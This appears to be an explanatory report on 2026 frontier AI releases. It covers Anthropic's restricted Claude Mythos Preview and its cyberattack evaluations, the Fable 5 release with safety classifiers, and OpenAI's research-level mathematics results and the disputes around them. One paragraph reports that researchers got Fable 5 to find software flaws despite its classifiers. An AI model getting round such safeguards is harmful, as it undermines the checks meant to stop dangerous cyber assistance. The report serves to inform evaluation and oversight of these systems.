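On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Within about a month, two outside organizations had published their own test results for it.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claims that AI models can now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company said that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

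Eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, got access as launch partners. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software could use the model to check their own code and open-source code. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs.

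Anthropic couldn't describe flaws that nobody had fixed yet, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the flaw's description. Once Anthropic reveals a description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written the description by April. The hashes aren't evidence of how much help the model had, though Anthropic said the model found nearly all the flaws without human steering.

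Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Anthropic was paying for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model had a clearer advantage in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

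### The simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to take control of all of it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the task would take people 20 hours.

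AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At Anthropic's price for participants, that many tokens would cost from $2,500 if all were input to $12,500 if all were output. Performance was still improving at the limit, so a larger budget would probably have raised the scores.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation. AISI published a second set of results in May, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, after receiving a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development).

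| Model | Generally available? | Complete attacks | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April report) | Yes | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version (April report) | No | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 (May report) | Yes | 3 of 10 | no figure published |
| Mythos Preview, newer version (May report) | No | 6 of 10 | no figure published |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good, the newer one would have led by this much about 18% of the time by chance. However, in 3 of 10 attempts the newer version also completed AISI's second simulation, which no model had completed before, so the improvement was probably real.

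The network was also easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the first published result. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that anyone could already use it. The matching interval for that result was therefore at most 23 days, assuming the public version of GPT-5.5 would attempt the task as readily as the one AISI tested. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thought such abilities were increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a rival could match a restricted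 model's cyber skills without prioritising them.

But GPT-5.5 had matched the weaker version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI distinguishes an early internal checkpoint from the "April" version that partners received on 7 April, and says the April version completed both simulations. AISI's first report therefore understated the capability of the model partners already had. In May, AISI still had no result showing a public model equalling the partners' version.

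### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured Mythos Preview on a wider range of software tasks. It uses the *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the model may finish much faster. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which gave o3 a horizon of around 110 minutes.

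METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve to the results. We can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, P is one half. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1. The model would then succeed on about 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

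On 8 May METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs shorter tasks and longer ones that the model usually fails, but it has few tasks that long. If a model solves nearly all of them, its 50% point lies beyond most of the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve and on a handful of results.

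METR (2026) reported in March, before the Mythos Preview result, that most reasonable changes to the model behind the curve would lower recent horizons for 50% success but often raise those for 80% success.

The publicly available Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is inside the interval for Mythos Preview, so METR's figures alone can't establish how large the restricted model's lead was. METR had no figure for GPT-5.5 for comparison. Because METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview, it may also have underestimated the model that partners were using.

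### Whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend

The METR result caused alarm online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the alarm was unjustified, since 50% success is a low bar and the tasks cover only software. He granted that Mythos was much better at coding than its predecessors, but argued that it was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. If he was right, the model Anthropic was withholding was about as capable as one would have expected a leading company to have by that spring.

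Marcus took the claim about the index from a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. Todd points out that Epoch AI had not released an official score for Mythos, so the claim relied on outsiders' estimates. Anthropic used its own version of the index, probably with more internal benchmarks, which complicates the comparison. The day after publishing the model's system card, Anthropic reworded it to clarify that this version was not Epoch AI's public one.

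Even if the estimates were right, a model can be near the trend in general ability and far above it in one field. Epoch AI built a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly tests of exploiting known flaws. On it, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). This is the best evidence that Anthropic was withholding something unusual, although some of the scores used in the index came from the developers themselves.

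AISI's results also weaken the objection about reliability, at least for cybersecurity. AISI has six self-contained cyber tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. But GPT-5.5 completed five of the six on every attempt, so these tasks are weak evidence of how far Mythos Preview leads the best public model.

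*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had predicted a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview, starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. That is well above METR's upper limit of 55 hours, but METR tested an early version of the model, with tasks too short to measure such a high value. The forecast also relied on Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview had completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, but three tasks are too few to settle the question.

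Marcus was right that the time-horizon chart didn't demonstrate a leap in general intelligence. There is much stronger evidence that Mythos Preview has a large lead in exploiting software flaws, mainly from tests published after he wrote.

### Fable 5 for the public, Mythos 5 for partners

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company went from saying no existing safeguards were sufficient to releasing a public version. Partners received Mythos 5, the less restricted configuration of the same model.

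Anthropic expected partners to find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. Both new models cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 40% of what partners would have paid for Mythos Preview. By the company's account, the public waited nine weeks for a model about as good at most work. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for 15 weeks by then. In a risk report, Anthropic said they used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data.

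The release lasted three days at first. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned on 1 July. The release interval would be 85 days if counted to that date.

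Fable 5 differs from Mythos 5 mainly in its *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect risky requests. They cover cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in the rest.

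In cybersecurity, the difference is large. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 handles those requests. On the security company Irregular's test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, according to scores Epoch AI collected. The 63-day release interval therefore applies to ordinary work such as programming, but not to offensive cybersecurity.

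The export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its classifiers. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, so the method had not exposed the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work.

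Anthropic later relaxed some of the limits. Fable 5.1, released in September, lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, though Anthropic designed its safeguards to keep blocking the other risky requests that Fable 5 blocked. On 6 October Anthropic expanded its programme for security professionals to three levels of access, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Access is still restricted to professionals who apply and qualify.

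## The unit-distance conjecture and the ten Astra problems, May to September 2026

On 20 May 2026, while only Anthropic's partners could use Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a famous conjecture in geometry. Unlike Olympiad problems, this problem had no known solution. Mathematicians had worked on it for nearly 80 years, and most of them expected the conjecture to be true.

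In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2*n*, because each point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

A finer grid does better. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, two points are one unit apart when they are 5 steps apart along a row or column, or 3 steps one way and 4 the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edge then has 12 partners, which makes about 6*n* pairs. With well-chosen grids, Erdős got the number of pairs to grow like

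*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*),

where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so this is only slightly faster than *n* itself. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. OpenAI (2026) reported that its model had found arrangements, for infinitely many values of *n*, with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

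### How the counterexample works

Mathematicians can treat each grid point as a complex number, *a* + *bi*. The model used larger number systems, in which each number has *f* complex coordinates instead of one. In suitable systems, many numbers have absolute value 1 in every coordinate. The construction takes all the numbers in a bounded region and keeps one coordinate of each to get a set of points in the plane. Adding a number whose coordinates all have absolute value 1 moves a point exactly one unit, and if the point isn't too near the edge of the region, it lands on another point in the set.

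*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the set has at most *A*^*f* points and at least *B*^*f* pairs, counting each pair from both ends, where *A* and *B* are fixed and *B* is larger. A set of *n* points therefore has at least *n*^(log *B* / log *A*) such pairs, and the exponent stays above 1 however large *f* becomes. If *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, for example, the exponent would be about 1.02. The argument needs number systems with ever more coordinates but the same *A* and *B*, which number theorists already knew how to build.

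In this version of the proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38. Will Sawin, one of the paper's nine authors, has raised the excess to 0.014, according to OpenAI. Even then, the extra factor is only about 25 for 10^100 points, so the result matters for how the number of pairs grows rather than for any pattern someone could draw.

Sawin also explained why people had missed the construction. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one number system and take ever larger regions of it. Every system gives the same growth as the original grid, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Most mathematicians were also trying to prove the conjecture. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believed the group would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled it a month earlier to look for one.

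Timothy Gowers, who had marked AlphaProof's solutions in 2024, was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things, without deep insight. He still said he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal without hesitation. The model seems to have relied more on broad knowledge and persistence than on new theory to solve a problem that many experts had failed to solve.

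### Who checked the proof

OpenAI had reason to check the proof carefully. In October 2025 its representatives claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, and one representative withdrew the claim after experts pointed out that people had already solved them, according to Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem*. This time two OpenAI researchers verified the proof, according to Computational Complexity (2026), and the company then asked outside mathematicians to check it.

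One of them, Daniel Litt, quickly convinced himself that it was correct. The nine authors wrote a simpler proof that takes only a few pages. OpenAI had chosen the reviewers, as it had for its olympiad proofs, but these reviewers published a complete argument that other experts could check. *Beyond the Library* (2026) independently formalised the original proof in 14,831 lines of Lean. The formalisation assumes two established theorems, whose statements were compared with the published sources by hand. Little doubt remains about the result.

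### What OpenAI disclosed about the model

OpenAI didn't name the model but described it as a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training in mathematics and no scaffold to search through proof strategies. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, but the announcement doesn't give the prompt, the cost or the number of problems in the collection. Alon and colleagues say that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the writing with OpenAI's Codex tool. OpenAI also published *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, but this is a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, so outsiders can't see what the company left out.

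After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models could solve the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. ypyl (2026), in *OpenAI Model Autonomously Solves 80-Year-Old Geometry Conjecture*, a summary on a personal website, gives a success rate of up to 48%. At that rate, four attempts would produce at least one proof about 93% of the time, so the original success was probably not just luck. The rate does not show how often the models could solve the other problems in the collection. Rybin, in *Understanding LLM math capabilities via search*, estimated that the solution cost under $100, but also that the public GPT-5.5 Pro solves minor open problems in only 0.4% of single attempts.

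When OpenAI mentioned the result again in August, it still referred only to "an unreleased model". It is unclear which later release, if any, included that model, so the case has no release interval.

Public models soon produced research too. In July OpenAI presented a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem more than 50 years old, timed to the full release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The same month, *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) credited its "decisive new idea" to GPT-5.6 Pro, but that paper used the number-field approach, which OpenAI had already published. No fair test can now show when a public model became able to disprove the unit-distance conjecture unaided, because later models may have been trained on the proof.

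### Ten results from Astra

On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, from an internal version of what it called its next major model, Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the main question in each case had seen no progress for at least a decade. Some results settle a question, as with the disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture about groups, and others improve a bound, such as the limit on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) later reported that OpenAI described the work as resolving the problems or making "substantial progress" on them.

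In one of the ten problems, each pair of guests at a party is assigned one of *k* colours. The problem is to find the largest number of guests for which this can be done without any three forming a triangle of a single colour. With two colours, that number is five.

Let *N*(*k*) be the largest party that can avoid one. If we take two copies of such a party and use a new colour for every pair between the copies, the new party is twice as large and still has no triangle of a single colour. So *N*(*k*) is at least 2^*k*. For an upper limit, pick one guest. The guests who share a red pair with that person can't have a red pair among themselves, so there are at most *N*(*k* − 1) of them. The same is true of every other colour, and therefore

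*N*(*k*) ≤ 1 + *k* · *N*(*k* − 1).

This gives limits of 2, 5, 16 and 65 for one to four colours, and the limits then grow about as fast as the factorial 1 × 2 × … × *k*. Mathematicians didn't know whether *N*(*k*) grows exponentially, like 2^*k* or 10^*k*, or faster. Astra proved that it grows faster, so for any number *C*, *N*(*k*) eventually exceeds *C*^*k*. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) counts this among the few Erdős problems solved by AI that had been famous in their field.

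Astra produced the arguments, people used it to turn them into manuscripts, and it then formalised each proof in Lean. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the manuscripts totalled 249 pages and that the public Lean files contained no unproven steps. Anyone can run the Lean check, so readers need to trust OpenAI's reviewers much less than they did in May.

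OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each solution, but OpenAI's wording suggests a total for all ten, or about $200 each. Astra's prices turned out to be about twice Sol's, so a customer would have paid closer to $4,000. OpenAI's figure excludes writing the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. As Willison pointed out, OpenAI also didn't disclose how many problems it had spent money on without success.

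OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 33 days after the announcement. Selected organisations got it first, and most subscribers waited somewhat longer. It is unclear whether customers got the same version that had found the proofs. OpenAI's staff also remained ahead of the public, since the company was soon reporting results from a later, stronger internal model.

### What Astra could solve on a fixed budget

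The ten problems are no longer a fair test of the released model because their solutions are public. The best substitute is FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI published two days before the rollout. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, selected 68 conjectures he considered important and difficult from the 652 problems still open. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and without internet access or human help. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and a separate checker confirms that it proved the right statement.

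A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Astra was probably better, not just lucky, because it solved the same two problems again on every further attempt.

Epoch AI's budget was less fixed than intended because OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices. The software charged Astra's tokens at Sol's prices, and the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by excluding a third solution, which had cost $405. That solution answered a question Erdős had asked in 1931, at 18, about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two work, but {3, 5, 6, 7} also works and has a smaller largest member than {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set of *n* numbers could never fall below some fixed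 fraction of 2^*n*. Astra proved that it can fall below any such fraction.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures.

| Erdős problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets with distinct sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Colouring infinite graphs | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
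| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees inside graphs | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Graphs that avoid a pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These costs make OpenAI's figure believable. The ten August solutions would have cost about $400 each at Astra's prices, within the range for successful attempts here. But most attempts failed, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the total cost at more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. In the fixed-budget test, the figure was roughly $10,000. So $2,000 may be an accurate price for ten successes, but it is a poor guide to what a mathematician would pay to have Astra solve an open problem of their choice.

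The 3% score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability. A model can find a correct argument and then run out of money formalising it. One complete Lean version of the 18-page unit-distance proof took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the paper could cite. Bloom also chose from problems still open in August, which excluded any that OpenAI had already solved and published.

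### The Leiden Declaration

The missing count of failures fits a wider complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote as saying that "successes are announced and failures are not". Tao also objected that companies often do not disclose costs or human guidance.

On 2 June, 13 days after the unit-distance announcement, a group of mathematicians and other scholars published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). According to Silicon Reckoner, they had worked on it for eight months, so it wasn't a reaction to that result, but Rodrigo Ochigame, one of the group, cited the result as an example of closed access, poor attribution and undisclosed methods. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and its *Signatories* page listed 4,443 names in July.

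The group objected to companies announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without a research paper or the information needed to evaluate the results. They argued that companies make these announcements on "market timelines", before mathematicians have assessed the work. They also argued that the publicity misleadingly treats particular mathematical tasks as measures of a product's general reasoning. They warned that model outputs often lack citations to the human work they draw on, and insisted that credit and responsibility for results belong to people.

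OpenAI published a proof and the mathematicians' companion paper with its May announcement. But Wood found that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work, and outsiders still don't know what the whole experiment cost.

OpenAI replied to the signatories in its August post. It said it respected their concerns but disagreed about authorship, arguing that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the proof was obtained. The company took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. It also pointed to a programme giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, though Astra was not yet available to the public. Unlike in May, OpenAI gave a cost for the successful solutions, but it still didn't say how many attempts had failed.

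## The OpenAI model behind the Navier–Stokes proof, September to December 2026

On 8 September 2026, five days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the company announced that a newer internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which has carried a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before.

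OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". The company had been training it since 28 August and was still training it when it published the proof. That date probably marks the start of a late stage of training, since four days would be very little time to train such a model from scratch.

### What the problem asks

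In modern notation the equations are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and *f* is any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid and the right side is the total force on it, so this is Newton's second law. The condition ∇ · u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed.

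Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, an event they call a singularity or blow-up. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't do this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* therefore predicts no immediate practical consequences from the answer.

A fluid's speed can become infinite while its total energy stays finite. Suppose a swirling region shrinks to half its width in every direction while its speed doubles. Its volume falls to an eighth and its energy per unit of volume rises fourfold, so its total energy halves. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretches long and thin, and speeds up as it shrinks, with finite energy throughout.

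The official description of the problem accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that a fluid's motion stays smooth forever if no outside force acts on it, either in infinite space or in space that repeats periodically. Statements C and D say that, in the same two settings, some smooth starting motion and smooth outside force lead to a breakdown. OpenAI's system proved C and D for a fluid that starts at rest. This answers the prize problem as the institute wrote it, but leaves open whether a breakdown can happen without an outside force.

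Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed the general strategy. They build an infinite sequence of "layers", each a solution without a singularity, and combine them into one solution that has a singularity. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough. A simpler sum shows how this happens:

sin(4x)/2 + sin(16x)/4 + sin(64x)/8 + …

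Each wave is smooth and half as high as the one before, so the sum is finite everywhere. But the waves also double in steepness, and the sum has no definite slope at any point. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had obtained singularities with rough forces by 2023. The remaining problem was to find layers whose forces add up to a smooth force.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. It gave its new model all the open ones and a few other important problems. The scaffold had many agents that could run code, read a saved copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group. OpenAI assigned separate groups to each of the four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem.

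Staff also assigned some easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with zero viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and found a solution that blows up without an outside force. This surprised the researchers, who then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched the agents to a later version of the model partway through and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

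The group that found the proof had around 10,000 agents working at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean.

The announced result therefore came from a model, a large scaffold and a team of people who decided where to direct the effort. OpenAI's unit-distance proof in May had come from one model in a single run, so it was better evidence of what a model could do alone. OpenAI did not report running the same scaffold with GPT-6 Astra, which would have separated the effect of the new model from the effect of using 10,000 agents.

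The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion across all the problems. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, a customer would have paid $6.5 million and $15 million respectively. OpenAI also told reporters that a similar effort would cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics research, told Quanta Magazine that the computation had cost several million dollars. These figures are compatible, since a company can run its own model for less than it charges customers. The internal model has no public price, and the token calculation excludes input tokens.

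The Euler result must have cost far less. If its agents wrote at the same average rate as those on Navier–Stokes, they produced about 0.7 billion tokens, which would cost about $37,000 at Astra's price. This estimate is rough because OpenAI gave only the order of magnitude for the larger group, and that group's size may have changed over the four days. But it suggests that the internal model could solve a major open problem for a sum some university departments could afford, and that OpenAI spent most of the millions on the harder Navier–Stokes problem and on problems the model failed to solve.

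### A proof in two versions

OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version together. The Clay Institute will take much longer to reach a verdict. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that the institute's rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

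A month after the announcement, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution. OpenAI replied that its models might have produced two different proofs.

If Hansen is right on both points, the theorem holds, but the paper's explanation of it could still be wrong. Lean has confirmed that a blow-up exists, but no computer has checked the paper's argument, which mathematicians will read to learn why it exists. They have to referee that argument in the ordinary way.

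The mismatch also makes it harder to say which model did what. GPT-6 Astra carried out the formalisation. If it replaced parts of the argument, a model that OpenAI was already rolling out to customers deserves some of the credit for the version that passed the check. OpenAI hasn't explained why the two versions differ.

### The dispute with Buckmaster and Alpöge

Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were already close to the same result. Buckmaster described their collaboration as purely personal, with no official involvement by either employer. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a post that takes its title from OpenAI's, they had worked for almost a year with Claude and Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol.

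Their breakthrough came on 15 August, when they found a blow-up in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. By 22 August they had verified it in Lean. They had planned to spend longer making the proof readable, but changed their minds when they learned that OpenAI had heard about their progress. They published three papers just before midnight on 7 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the Euler paper, which he called "AI slop".

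Buckmaster asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt. He says the company took some time to answer, and eventually agreed that it had sent the prompt after information about the pair's work had reached it. This is consistent with OpenAI's public account, in which the company says it started on 1 September because of a rumour that it later realised was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. Altman wrote that "we were curious if ours could do it too".

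They disagree about whether OpenAI had anything more than a rumour. The pair had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on them, and says he got no answer at the time. OpenAI later said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it was unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

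Whether OpenAI could have trained on the drafts depends partly on the type of Codex account used. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (2026), from the anonymous newsletter Popular AI, the company may train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. Live Science couldn't establish which type Buckmaster had used.

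Buckmaster was suspicious because OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a smooth force, and almost nobody else he knew of was trying to produce a blow-up that way. The company says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. The agents could have found the strategy without the pair's drafts, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their work, the agents could read a copy of the internet, and two of the official problem's four versions involve smooth forces. Training on the drafts may still have made the model better at using the strategy, and only OpenAI has the records to find out. Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation, but says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the data and isn't accusing anyone.

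They also argued about credit. Buckmaster says that in calls on 6 September Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge not to be an author, because he worked for a competitor. He also says that when he threatened to go public, he was told "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and, according to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, specifically denied asking for Alpöge's name to be removed. OpenAI says it offered to publish at the same time as the pair and to recognise their priority, and it credits them with the first proof for the forced Euler equations.

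Terence Tao warned that a rumour alone can now set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem before the original researchers finish, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. Willison compared this to computer security, where a rumour of an unfixed flaw can be enough for someone to send agents to look for it. The rumour in this case was wrong, since the pair had not solved a Millennium problem, but it was still useful to OpenAI as a sign that it was time to spend millions of dollars on such problems.

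### How close the public tools came

The two groups proved different theorems.

| Problem | Alpöge and Buckmaster | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, with a smooth outside force | Blow-up, verified in Lean by 22 August | Not its target |
| Euler, with no outside force | Not solved | Blow-up |
| Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity | Claimed, not yet verified on 7 September | Not its target |
| Navier–Stokes, with a smooth outside force (the prize problem) | Not solved | Blow-up, verified in Lean by 6 September |

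OpenAI's results are stronger. A singularity in the Euler equations is harder to produce without an outside force than with one, and full viscosity resists a blow-up more than weakened viscosity does. But two weeks before OpenAI gave its agents the problem, the pair had overcome the roughness of the combined force, the obstacle that had stopped Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Nobody can know whether the pair would have reached Navier–Stokes, or how long it would have taken them.

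OpenAI's unreleased system was therefore not far beyond what experts could do with public models, though the public models needed far more help. Two specialists spent most of a year on the problem, already knew which obscure line of research to pursue, and made slow progress until August. OpenAI's system took four days and, by the company's account, received far fewer mathematical ideas from its staff, though they gave it a great deal of computation.

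Alpöge works for a company whose staff can use unreleased models, and Buckmaster names GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in his account but doesn't say which versions of Claude they used. He says they used Astra only to write up and check their arguments. They may have used only public versions of Claude, since the collaboration was private, but outsiders can't confirm this. The pair announced further results in November.

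The European Mathematical Society praised OpenAI's achievement but objected to the secrecy around the model. Its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls it a "major problem" for open science that mathematicians can't generally use the system. Who has access to the computation matters a lot if four days of it can beat a year of expert work.

### The 722 manuscripts

In September OpenAI also said its internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, without naming them. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts on GitHub. They form 372 "families", each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

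International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most striking claims. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, if a widely held belief in computer science is true, computers can't efficiently find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. Another is a solution to the free group factor problem, a question from the 1940s about infinite-dimensional algebra. A third is a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where it would have none if the Riemann hypothesis were true.

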